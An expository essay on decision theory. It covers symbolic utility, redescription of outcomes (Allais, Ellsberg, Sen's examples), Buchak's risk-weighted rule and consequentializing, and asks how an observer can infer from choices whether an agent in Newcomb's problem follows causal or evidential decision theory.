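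Nozick notices a related problem with people who take both boxes. One person might give weight only to CDT, while another might also give a little weight to EDT but attach great symbolic utility to following her best estimate of what rationality requires. Nozick writes that distinguishing the two would be a subtle matter.

### Why symbolic utility is a separate term

Nozick could have included symbolic utility in the payoffs used in CDT and EDT. One reason not to is that symbolic value does not shrink in proportion to probability. A one-tenth chance of reaching a goal need not have one-tenth of the goal's symbolic value, and may not symbolise the goal at all. Certainty can itself be a symbol, so raising a probability from 0.9 to 1 matters more to people than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

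The other reason is that an act's meaning depends on the alternatives. Staying silent in the prisoner's dilemma can symbolise being a cooperative person because silence is the dominated act and both prisoners do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If the partner's options or payoffs changed, silence could mean something else, even if the agent faced the same possible prison terms. Nozick concludes that we cannot represent the symbolism by adding a fixed amount to every payoff of the act.

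That conclusion is right about a bonus carried from one problem to another, but within a single problem the symbolic term works exactly like an act bonus. If an agent gives no weight to EDT, dividing its decision values by Wc leaves the CDT value plus Ws × SU / Wc. For the causal and symbolic agent in the table, that last term is a bonus of about 9,889 for one-boxing. Nozick argues that we have to ask again what the act means when the problem changes. This makes the symbolic term more believable as psychology but less useful for prediction, unless we also know what gives the act its meaning.

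Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, defends the separate term by drawing on Frank Ramsey's 1926 method for measuring beliefs and desires. Ramsey needed "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a book, but does not mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails or the reverse. If the coin is neutral for her, her credence in heads must be 0.5, and we can use the coin to measure her other utilities. A bet on whether she will betray a friend would not work, because she cares about the betrayal as well as the prize.

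Cooper argues that symbolic utility resembles Ramsey's non-neutral propositions, so it is part of the apparatus we use to construct expected utility, and we can neither reduce it to expected utility nor ignore it. Cooper thinks decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea of normative decision theory, and that expected utility is a good enough approximation when nothing symbolic is at stake. Nozick similarly asks that we calibrate utilities in situations where acts have no relevant evidential or symbolic connections.

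The comparison supports the claim that people care about some propositions for their own sake, and that measurement has to start with other propositions. It gives less support to the weighted sum, because someone who follows CDT and cares about betrayal also cares about some propositions for their own sake, and Lewis's formula can already represent that.

### Who does the choosing

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, accounts for the value of acts without symbols or weights. He distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is what people end up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led there. His example is a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host assigned him that chair, but he may take another if he chooses for himself. He ends up in a worse chair but is still maximizing,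 because "being given the best chair" and "grabbing the best chair" are different comprehensive outcomes. The guest's preferences depend on who chooses, which Sen calls chooser-dependence.

The guest could have any of several motives on our list. He may think grabbing is wrong, want to express courtesy, or not want to find out that he is greedy. We can't tell which from Sen's distinction, but it suggests an experiment that can be useful for all kinds of acts. We keep the culmination outcome the same, change who chooses, and see whether the agent's preference changes.

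Sen later went further, arguing in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (Sen, 2005) that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. On that view, the guest may not weigh manners against comfort at all. In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd sees a dilemma: if the commitment comes from outside the agent's own motives, the act does not express the agent's agency, but if it comes from inside, it has not displaced the agent's goals. Cudd proposes a broader theory of agency to resolve this.

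An agent that places a finite bonus on an act would choose differently for some sum of money, while an agent following a strict rule might not switch for any sum. To an observer, the bonus can therefore look like a strict rule only while the stakes are below it.

### "Because cooperating is right"

Suppose an agent takes one box and explains that cooperating is right. This reason is strange in the standard problem, because nobody seems to gain when the agent leaves the thousand behind. The agent may think it owes something to a predictor who trusted it, but the reason makes better sense in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent has a partner to cooperate with. If the agent is sincere, it should cooperate there too, even when cooperation is bad news for the agent itself.

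Take the version with prison terms, but with a partner who chooses the opposite of what the agent chooses with probability 0.8. The EDT values are now:

Silence: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−8) = −6.6

Confession: 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1

An EDT agent that cares only about its own sentence stays silent with a near-copy but confesses with this partner. If our agent stays silent with both, it must care about something besides its own sentence, though it may still follow either CDT or EDT. To stay silent with this partner, a CDT agent still needs a bonus for silence of just over 2 years, while an EDT agent now needs one of more than 5.6 years.

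The agent may care about the partner, whose sentence is 7 years longer if the agent confesses and the partner is silent, and 5 years longer if both confess. That would be an ordinary concern for outcomes. To distinguish it from valuing loyalty itself, we can use Sen's experiment and let a lawyer answer for the agent. An agent that cares only about the two sentences will be satisfied as long as the lawyer stays silent. An agent that values its own loyalty may accept a slightly longer sentence to answer in person, and may mind the lawyer's confession less than its own.

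Repeated play helps distinguish valuing cooperation itself from valuing what it symbolises. Nozick expects cooperation to lose symbolic utility as the partner defects more often. Suppose the partner has always defected and this is the last round, so cooperating can't influence later play. An agent that values the act type should still give up as much payoff as usual to cooperate, while one that values the symbol should be less willing. If the agent values doing what is right because it is right, a bribe to cooperate could remove some of that value by giving the agent a different reason.

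These choices test whether the agent values cooperation. To learn about its decision rule, we need a case where the choice provides evidence but there is nobody to cooperate with. Schmidtz and Wright retell one from Nozick's 1969 paper. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The disease is genetically linked to an inclination towards academic work. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but choosing athletics would be evidence that Tom is his father. An EDT agent in Joe's place gives up the academic career if the disease is bad enough and the choice is strong enough evidence. A CDT agent that took one box only because cooperating is right has no reason to give up that career, so it becomes an academic.

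If our agent gives up the academic career, its remark about cooperation does not explain all of its choices. An observer could still keep the CDT explanation by adding a dislike of acts that are signs of disease. Similarly, if the agent chose the academic career, an observer could keep the EDT explanation by adding a strong enough love of scholarship. The love of scholarship is a familiar taste that we could look for in Joe's other choices. The dislike of bad signs would again make CDT's choices depend on what an act is evidence of, and whether an observer may ascribe this dislike depends on which features of an act can count as part of its outcome.

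## Which features of an act may count as part of its outcome

To explain Joe's choice by a dislike of bad signs, an observer has to count "being a sign of disease" as part of what Joe gets. Decision theorists use the term "redescription of outcomes" for including features of the act or the choice situation in the outcome, so that utility can depend on them. They have mostly debated it in cases without predictors, where sensible people seem to violate a principle of rational choice.

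If we describe people's options only by the goods they yield, such as money or cake, some of their choices break a principle of rational choice. But these people also care about something the description leaves out, such as manners or regret. Defenders of redescription argue that an outcome should include everything the agent cares about, and that once it does, the choices no longer break the principle. Critics usually accept that people have such concerns, but deny that we may put every concern into the outcome, because an observer who can add any feature can make any choice fit the principle.

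### Cake, tea and a sure million

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, take two of their examples from Sen. In one, a guest who chooses first takes the medium slice of cake from a plate with a small, a medium and a large slice, but takes the small slice when the plate has only the small and medium ones. This violates the contraction property, a basic consistency condition which requires that someone who chooses an option from a set also choose it from any smaller subset that contains it. No ranking of the slices fits both choices, because the medium slice would have to rank both above and below the small one.

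The guest never takes the largest slice because he is being polite. We can redescribe the options as "the largest slice" and "the second-largest slice", which makes them comprehensive outcomes in Sen's sense. The medium slice is then a different outcome on each plate, and the guest takes the second-largest slice both times.

In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea when the alternative is to stay at home, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. We can redescribe the outcome as "tea in a house where people take cocaine". The extra option gives the person information about the host, so a change in belief explains the change in choice, without the rule of conduct involved in the cake example.

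The economist Maurice Allais published a harder case in 1953. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, gives a version in dollars, which we can set out as draws from an urn with 100 numbered balls:

| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

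Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Most also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is much larger. No utilities for the three sums fit both preferences. Preferring A to B requires

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0) + 0.89 × u($1m)

and subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0)

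Preferring D to C requires the opposite inequality. The two choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If two gambles give the same result in some states, replacing that result with another in both should not change which gamble the agent prefers. A and B both pay $1 million on balls 12–100. Replacing that million with nothing turns A into C and B into D.

The usual redescription appeals to regret. Drawing ball 11 and winning nothing is worse for someone who chose B, and so gave up a certain million, than for someone who chose D and would probably have won nothing anyway. So the outcome on ball 11 becomes "$0 with regret" in B and remains "$0" in D.

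Suppose the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 80 and 100. Without regret, the expected utilities are 80 for A, 81.2 for B, 8.8 for C and 10 for D, so the agent should choose B over A and D over C. If "$0 with regret" has utility −150, B falls to 79.7 and the agent should choose A and D, as most people do. Any utility below −120 gives the same result. On this scale, the regret has to be worse than gaining $5 million is good, which is hard to believe. But if $1 million has utility 90 instead of 80, any utility below −10 is enough. An observer who knows only the choices can pick whichever scale makes the amount of regret look reasonable.

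### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak prefers to change the decision rule. She describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. If expected utility theory assigns utilities only to amounts of money, it has to give Bob a lower utility for the second $50, as if he were Alice.

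That can produce bad predictions elsewhere. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however wealthy they were. If their utility for money explains the refusal, and extra money never becomes more valuable to them as they get richer, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, which hardly anyone would do.

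In Buchak's theory, a third element joins credence and utility. The risk function r converts the probability of doing better into the weight that the agent gives to doing better. For a gamble with a worse result x and a better result y, which has probability p, the risk-weighted value is

u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². If Bob's utility equals the number of dollars, the coin flip is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, so he takes the $50. With more than two results, the agent starts with the utility of the worst one and adds each further gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

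With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 80 and 100, this rule yields the usual Allais choices without counting regret as part of any outcome. B has a 0.99 probability of paying at least $1 million and a 0.10 probability of paying $5 million, so its value is 0.9801 × 80 + 0.01 × 20 = 78.61. A is still worth 80.

Buchak treats r as part of the rule because people have to decide whether to secure something decent or gamble on something excellent, as well as how much they want each result and how likely each act is to bring it about. Two people with the same desires and beliefs can differ on whether to gamble. Buchak regards that decision as a choice of means, and thinks that redescription fails because it turns a concern about the whole gamble into a concern about each of its results.

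She calls such redescriptions global. A global redescription would make the outcome "$1 million as a result of choosing gamble B", whereas "$0 with regret" refers to a feeling someone has when ball 11 comes up. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, reports her complaint that unrestricted use of global redescriptions would make expected utility theory trivial.

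But global redescription does work as mathematics. Schwarz cites a 2015 article by Richard Pettigrew, *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory*, which shows how to rephrase Buchak's model by keeping the ordinary expected utility formula and putting the attitude to risk into the utilities of richer outcomes. The bonuses that made CDT imitate EDT can also do this. For each gamble, we subtract its expected utility from its risk-weighted value and add the difference to all its outcomes:

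| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value | Bonus for the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.00 | 80.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 81.20 | 78.61 | −2.59 |
| C | 8.80 | 0.97 | −7.83 |
| D | 10.00 | 1.00 | −9.00 |

With these bonuses, an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses exactly as Buchak's agent does. Rescaling the outcomes also reproduces these choices, but it is as odd here as it was in Newcomb's problem, because it describes someone who picks B and then hopes to win $1 million instead of $5 million. The $5 million in B has probability 0.10 but a weight of only 0.01, so its utility falls from 100 to 10. The $1 million has probability 0.89 and weight 0.9801 − 0.01 = 0.9701, so its utility rises from 80 to 87.2.

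The dispute about Buchak's theory is the closest parallel to the dispute about one-boxing. In both, an observer can describe an agent as following an unusual rule with ordinary desires, or a standard rule with desires that depend on the act. The second description is safe from refutation only if the observer may choose new bonuses for each problem. If the risk function r and the utilities of money stay fixed, they determine the bonus for every gamble, and the redescribed theory makes the same falsifiable predictions as Buchak's. Its utility function then has to include her whole formula, just as a utility function that makes CDT match EDT in every problem has to include the evidential calculation.

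### Is redescription too easy?

One of Baccelli and Mongin's three complaints about redescription is that it is often incomplete. The usual redescription includes regret only on ball 11, where it is useful, but someone who chooses A and draws ball 5 has missed out on $5 million and may regret that too. An observer who explains one-boxing by the shame of looking greedy should likewise consider whether the agent would regret leaving a guaranteed thousand dollars behind.

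Baccelli and Mongin also complain that redescribing the outcomes saves principles in a trivial way. After the redescription, B and D no longer have the same result on ball 11, so the sure-thing principle does not apply to the Allais choices and neither forbids nor supports them. Baccelli and Mongin want the principle, given the preference for A over B, to imply the preference for D over C once we have described the outcomes properly.

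Their remaining complaint is that redescription is isolated from the rest of decision theory, which has developed theories of regret and disappointment that a redescriber could use. Baccelli and Mongin find a problem for the redescription when they apply these theories to the Allais case. A gamble's regret on a given ball is how much worse it turns out than the alternative on that ball. Under the minimax regret rule, the agent picks the gamble whose largest regret is smallest. With our utilities, the largest regret is 100 − 80 = 20 for A and 80 − 0 = 80 for B, so the agent chooses A. The largest regret is also 20 for C and 80 for D, because balls 12–100 add no regret, so the agent chooses C and does not show the Allais pattern.

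Disappointment depends on the gap between what the agent gets and what the same gamble could have paid. B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $0.5 million, so getting nothing is a bigger disappointment in B. Suppose a shortfall of up to half a million doesn't bother the agent, but a shortfall of $1.39 million lowers utility by 150 units. B is then worth 79.7 and the other gambles keep their original values, so the agent chooses A and D. (In Baccelli and Mongin's own illustration, gambles are ranked by their worst result, which would put C above D because getting nothing is less disappointing in C. Weighting the results by probability avoids this problem.) This theory explains the choices, but the disappointment on ball 11 now depends on what the gamble pays on the other balls, which the sure-thing principle excludes. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither theory can both explain the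 Allais choices and save the principle.

Baccelli and Mongin are more favourable to a redescription of Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. An urn holds one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The redescription changes the states as well as the outcomes, by separating what the urn contains from which ball comes out. They infer that a redescription should revise the decision problem as a whole. An observer who applies this advice to Newcomb's problem would also consider whether the agent has different beliefs about the situation, such as Neal's suspicion that the agent might be the predictor's simulation.

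Schwarz denies that redescribing outcomes needs a special justification. He thinks economists and philosophers use "expected utility" for different projects. Economists want regularities in what people buy, from which they can derive laws of supply and demand. They get these by assuming that utility depends only on material goods. A theory that fitted any behaviour would be useless to them. Philosophers want a general account of how to promote one's goals, whatever they are, given one's information. Such an account should fit any behaviour, because for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

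On this view, describing outcomes by money alone is not a neutral default. Schwarz mentions two standard alternatives. An outcome can be a complete possible world or, as in Lewis's theory, a proposition that settles everything the agent cares about. Neither is ad hoc, and under both, an agent that cares about one-boxing gets a different outcome by taking one box than by taking both.

Schwarz is right about the theory of rational choice. If an agent cares about one-boxing, it will choose badly by following a theory that ignores this. But an observer who wants to know whether the agent cares about one-boxing cannot find out from a framework that can represent any concern. Like Schwarz's economist, the observer needs a theory that some choices would contradict.

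The triviality objection is also weaker against some act-dependent utilities than others. If an agent follows CDT and values one-boxing itself at a fixed $5,000, this implies a choice for every sum in the clear box, the kind of implication Baccelli and Mongin ask for. A bonus inferred from the choice itself has no such implications.

### Rules for telling outcomes apart

Several philosophers have tried to limit redescription by saying when two outcomes count as different. To apply their proposals to one-boxing, suppose that the clear box is empty and the agent knows that the opaque box holds a million. Taking one box and taking both then yield the same million, and the question is whether "a million from taking one box" and "a million from taking both" are different outcomes.

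Under John Broome's rule, two outcomes count as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" here may mean only that the agent's preferences are consistent, or it may mean that the agent has a good reason for the preference. An agent can consistently prefer the million from one box, so on the first reading the rule lets a liking for one-boxing, and almost anything else, count as part of the outcome. On the second reading, a prisoner's wish not to betray a partner easily meets the standard, but a bare liking for taking one box, when nobody gains or loses by it, probably doesn't. A one-boxer's wish not to look greedy might meet it, but only if picking up an empty box were greedy.

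Johan Gustafsson's version, from 2022, treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. Whether this excludes the liking for one-boxing again depends on whether rationality forbids caring which act produced the money. If rationality permits this odd taste, the agent need not be indifferent, and "a million from taking one box" counts as a separate outcome. Regret is a further difficulty, because the rule compares outcomes the agent gets for certain. We can easily give someone a certain million for taking one box, but it is harder to make sense of giving someone, for certain, the regret of having lost a gamble.

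James Dreier objects that Broome's rule is about a possible agent instead of the actual one. Someone might have chosen A and D because of regret, but the actual person might have been confused, and a regret they never felt does not remove the violation. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a rule that Buchak draws from Dreier's work: outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Under this rule, a liking for one-boxing, however strange, may count as part of the outcome if the agent has it, but not if the agent follows EDT and wants only money.

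Dreier's rule gives the right answer in both cases, but an observer needs to know the agent's preferences before applying it. Dreier suggests asking the agent. Baccelli and Mongin think this would work for the polite guest but not for the Allais gambles, where the theorist invented the redescription and people might not understand it. They also distinguish whether the agent can tell the outcomes apart as the theorist does from whether it ranks them as the theorist supposes, and the observer would have to establish both. A guest might know which slice is the polite one and not care. An agent might likewise see that it is taking one box without placing any value on that.

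The equal-payoff case offers a partial test. Suppose an agent already knows that both acts would yield the same million. If it pays $5 to take only the opaque box, that is good evidence that it cares about the act. EDT would not explain the payment if the agent wanted only money, because taking one box would give it no new evidence about what it will receive. If the agent refuses to pay, any liking it has for one-boxing in that situation is worth less than $5. An observer could still redescribe the agent's values again and say that it likes one-boxing only when the contents are hidden.

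A third rule, which Buchak draws from Philip Pettit, distinguishes outcomes by properties that the agent desires or dislikes. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule, since such properties are the agent's reasons for its preferences. The rule does require the observer to name a property. But "being the act of taking one box" and "being good news" are both properties an agent can desire, so the rule excludes neither the liking for one-boxing nor the Calvinist's love of signs if the agent actually has it.

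Schwarz argues against both Broome and Gustafsson with an example. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone irrationally prefers x and would pay to get it. Under Broome's and Gustafsson's rules, x and y must have the same utility, so this person breaks the expected utility rule when she pays. Schwarz thinks instead that this person does exactly what she should do given her desire, and that the desire is at fault.

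Suppose a CDT agent takes one box because it values doing so at $5,000, for no good reason, and suppose rationality forbids valuing the act this way. An observer who follows Broome or Gustafsson may not count that value in the agent's utility. Because the observer may count only dollars, and considers only CDT and EDT, they must wrongly conclude that the agent follows EDT. Excluding irrational desires from utility can therefore identify an agent's decision rule only if the observer assumes the agent has no such desires.

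In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, Bruno Verbeek considers a stricter limit. His central case, which comes from the economist Mark Machina, is a mother with one treat to give and two children. She does not mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either one. The natural way to redescribe the outcome is to say that the winner gets the treat fairly. Verbeek argues that this conflicts with consequentialism, because fairness depends on how the result came about, while under consequentialism only what follows the moment of choice counts.

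A strictly forward-looking rule would not count "a million that I got by taking one box" as an outcome, since only the million is in the future. It would allow a warm feeling afterwards, if the agent valued the feeling and not how it came about. But Verbeek does not recommend the rule as a requirement of rationality. The rule would also exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation, which Verbeek finds unacceptable.

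### Acts that nobody could perform

Even if we may include the act in the outcome, doing so can undermine the theorems that let us infer utilities from choices. *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed's review of Buchak's 2013 book, describes Savage's theory as starting with a set of states and a set of outcomes. Its acts are all the functions from states to outcomes, so there is an act for every way of assigning an outcome to each state. These include constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. The agent must have preferences among all the acts.

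When outcomes are sums of money, we can at least imagine the acts, though they may be unrealistic. For example, someone could offer a ticket that pays $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. The ticket becomes impossible if each outcome includes the act that was taken. It would have to yield "a million from taking one box" in one state and "a thousand from taking both" in the other, so whether the agent takes one box or both would have to depend on a state that it cannot see.

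Newcomb's problem has two states and, if each outcome includes the act chosen, four outcomes. Savage's theory requires an act for every function from states to outcomes, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 acts. Four of these involve taking one box in both states, and another four involve taking two boxes in both. The other eight are impossible because they combine one-boxing in one state with two-boxing in the other. Global redescription of the Allais gambles also creates impossible acts, since no gamble can pay "$1 million from choosing A" on one ball and "$0 from choosing B" on another.

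This shows that we cannot use Savage's theorem to measure the agent's act-dependent utilities, though the agent may still have them. We could ask the agent to imagine the impossible acts, but its answers would be poor evidence of those utilities.

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the impossible acts by replacing states, acts and outcomes with propositions. The agent has a credence P and a value V for each proposition, and the value of "α or β", when they cannot both be true, is

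V(α or β) = [P(α) × V(α) + P(β) × V(β)] / [P(α) + P(β)]

In Jeffrey's theory, "I take one box and get a million" is an ordinary proposition, and agents can value it as highly as they like. But Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, stress that Ethan Bolker's theorem for this theory identifies less than Savage's. An agent's preferences generally do not fix a unique set of credences, so they do not fully separate beliefs from desires.

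Suppose exactly one of two propositions is true, and an agent has credence 0.5 in each and assigns them values of 1 and −1. We can multiply each credence by 1 + 0.5V, where V is the proposition's value, and divide each value by the same number. The credences become 0.75 and 0.25, and the values become 2/3 and −2. Each product of credence and value is unchanged, and if we make the same change to every proposition, the agent's preferences stay the same. The preferences therefore fit both sets of credences and values, which is the same ambiguity that arose with Karni's state-dependent utilities.

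Mongin and Baccelli discuss two remedies. The first assumes that values have no upper or lower limit, which makes the change impossible because 1 + 0.5V would be negative for some proposition. The second, from James Joyce, adds to the data the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable. Both remedies determine the credences, but Mongin and Baccelli consider the assumption about values artificial, and Joyce's addition gives up the usual aim of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. An observer who wants to include acts in outcomes therefore has to either learn less from choices or bring in other evidence.

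### Recasting moral theories as consequentialist

Moral philosophers have had a very similar argument about whether every moral theory is a form of consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains how to recast a rival theory as consequentialist by counting whatever makes acts wrong under that theory as a bad feature of outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, an outcome in which someone breaks a promise ranks lower. Philosophers now often take an act's outcome to be everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including the act itself.

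The ranking of outcomes may have to differ between people. Most of us think that Abe should not break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But one broken promise is better than two, other things being equal. To count breaking the promise as wrong, a consequentialist can say that Abe should rank his own broken promise as worse than two broken by others.

If this always worked, consequentialism would exclude nothing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that it does not always work if there has to be a single ranking of possible worlds, the same for every agent and every choice. He shows that a moral theory fits such a ranking exactly when it meets three conditions:

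- **Agent neutrality:** which worlds it is right to choose from a given set does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every set of options contains at least one right option.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice where x is available.

Brown's dominance condition concerns consistency between choices and is different from the dominance reasoning that supports two-boxing. The polite guest violates Brown's condition because the medium slice makes the small one the wrong choice on one plate but not on the other.

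The proof constructs the ranking from choices between two worlds. We rank y at least as high as x if y is right when x and y are the only options. Because there are no dilemmas, any two worlds are comparable. Now suppose that z ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as x, but x ranks above z. If all three are available, z is wrong by dominance because x is an option. If y were right while z was wrong, z would also be wrong in a choice between y and z alone, which contradicts their ranking. So y is wrong too. By the same reasoning x is wrong, and the agent faces a dilemma, which the second condition excludes. The ranking therefore contains no such cycles.

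Some familiar moral theories fail these conditions. Suppose you violate a right in one world and I violate one in another. A theory that requires each of us to avoid violating rights ourselves requires you to choose the second world and me to choose the first, so it breaks agent neutrality. A theory with absolute prohibitions allows dilemmas if every option available to someone breaks a prohibition.

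Brown's example of a theory that breaks dominance permits any act that produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option with 80 is wrong and the one with 100 is right. If we replace the 120 with 60, the threshold falls to 80 and both are right. No fixed ranking can place 100 above 80 in the first choice and equal to it in the second.

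One might reply that each agent should have their own ranking. Brown considers a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and an agent. But nobody chooses between pairs that contain different agents, so we could change how those pairs compare without changing what anyone should do. If one ranking fits the theory, many do, so no single ranking defines "the good" that everyone should maximize. Brown makes the same objection to rankings that vary with the set of options.

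Other philosophers think Brown concedes too little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Dreier replies that theories with inescapable dilemmas are implausible, so it does not matter if consequentialism cannot match them. Martin Peterson would match them by allowing a cyclic ranking, in which every option has a better alternative. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that consequentialism can include prohibitions like Abe's without values that differ between agents.

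The most important limit on the proof, which Brown himself mentions, is that it assumes any agent could face any set of worlds. If we consider only realistic choices, the worlds I can bring about are ones in which I do the choosing, so my options and yours may never overlap, in which case agent neutrality would exclude nothing.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem when outcomes become too detailed. If outcomes include only the act and the money, "a million from taking one box" can occur both with a 99% predictor and with one that guesses at random, and it must have the same utility in both cases. This constraint kept a CDT agent with fixed credences from matching an EDT agent in both problems. If outcomes also include the predictor's accuracy, the two problems have no outcomes in common, and comparing them no longer counts against any explanation. For an observer, it therefore matters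 less whether outcomes may include the act than whether they may be so detailed that no two problems share an outcome.

Suppose an observer does allow this and finds a utility function with which CDT matches EDT in every possible problem. Dreier's view of moral theories suggests that the two explanations would then be the same explanation in different notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, disagrees about the moral case. A consequentialist may say that an act is right because it does the most good, and a Kantian may say that it is right because it respects people as ends in themselves. They disagree about why the act is right even if they always agree about which acts are right. Schroeder warns economists and decision theorists against reading too much into models that represent other moral theories in consequentialist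 form.

If Schroeder is right, there could still be a fact about whether a particular one-boxer reasons from the evidence or follows CDT and has a taste that happens to grow with the predictor's accuracy. An observer could not tell which from its choices and would need other evidence, such as how the agent reasons before it chooses.

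## What outcome-only utilities and constant act bonuses let an observer infer

An observer can learn about an agent's decision rule from choices alone by excluding some utility functions in advance. If utility depends only on money, a single choice can rule out CDT. If the agent may also value one-boxing for its own sake, the observer needs several choices and has to assume that this value stays the same across problems.

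We still assume that the observer knows the agent's beliefs, but these must be the agent's beliefs about its own case. Neal describes a case in which a predictor who is right 99% of the time asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If the contestant is one and knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, so she takes both boxes under EDT as well as CDT. An observer who relied on the 99% record instead of her credences would wrongly conclude that she does not follow EDT.

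### When only money matters

Suppose that utility depends only on money and rises with it, with no other limit on its shape. Let c be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, two-boxing leads by

c × [u($1,001,000) − u($1,000,000)] + (1 − c) × [u($1,000) − u($0)]

Both brackets are positive because the agent prefers more money to less, so the total is positive for every c from 0 to 1. If the agent takes one box, the observer can therefore conclude that it does not follow CDT, without knowing c or how much the agent values an extra thousand dollars.

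Two-boxing tells the observer much less. Imagine someone who needs $1,000 today for an operation and has little use for more. Her utilities might be 0 for nothing, 0.995 for $1,000, 1 for $1,000,000 and 1.0005 for $1,001,000. With a 99% predictor, the EDT values are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1.0005 + 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.995055

She takes both boxes, just as a CDT agent would. She would take only one if the predictor's accuracy exceeded about 99.5%. But if the predictor ever errs, an EDT agent who values the thousand almost as much as the million could still take both boxes. Two-boxing therefore rules out EDT only if the predictor is perfect, because an EDT agent then compares a certain million with a certain thousand. Neal finds it hard to see how a participant could be absolutely certain that the predictor is perfect.

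The observer can avoid this problem by offering the agent a choice between two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing. Ticket B pays $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise $1,000. A random device decides the result, so CDT and EDT agree about the tickets. For an EDT agent that cares only about money, ticket A is worth as much as one-boxing and ticket B as much as two-boxing. An agent that prefers ticket A but takes both boxes therefore does not follow EDT, whatever the shape of its utility function. The woman who needs the operation prefers ticket B, so her two-boxing is compatible with both rules.

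Ruling out CDT does not establish EDT if FDT or another rule is also a candidate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that learns from numerical rewards in a version of Newcomb's problem. Its designers set the rewards, so they know that it has no separate liking for either act. When the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, one-boxing is the better policy, and the agent learns it. The agent follows a third theory, distinct from CDT and EDT, built for environments that may depend on the agent's own policy.

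*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) notes that many causal theories require that an outcome's value not depend on the act and state that produced it. Lewis's version does not require this, and in the others we can satisfy the requirement by including the act in the description of the outcome. An observer who assumes that the agent values only money therefore has to defend that assumption as a claim about what this agent cares about.

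### A bonus that stays the same

Now suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount and also places a constant bonus b, measured in dollars, on one-boxing. The clear box holds T, the opaque box holds M or nothing, and the predictor is right with probability p whichever act the agent chooses. Under CDT, the values are:

One-boxing: c × M + b

Two-boxing: c × M + T

The agent takes one box when b exceeds T. Under EDT, the values are:

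One-boxing: p × M + b

Two-boxing: (1 − p) × M + T

The agent takes one box when (2p − 1) × M + b exceeds T. We can combine the two conditions by writing w for the weight on the evidence, which is 0 for CDT and 1 for EDT. The agent takes one box when

w × (2p − 1) × M + b > T

The left-hand side is the agent's switching point, the sum in the clear box at which it changes from one box to two.

In this formula, a bonus for one-boxing has the same effect as a smaller sum in the clear box, so an observer who allows for such a bonus can no longer conclude from one-boxing that the agent doesn't follow CDT.

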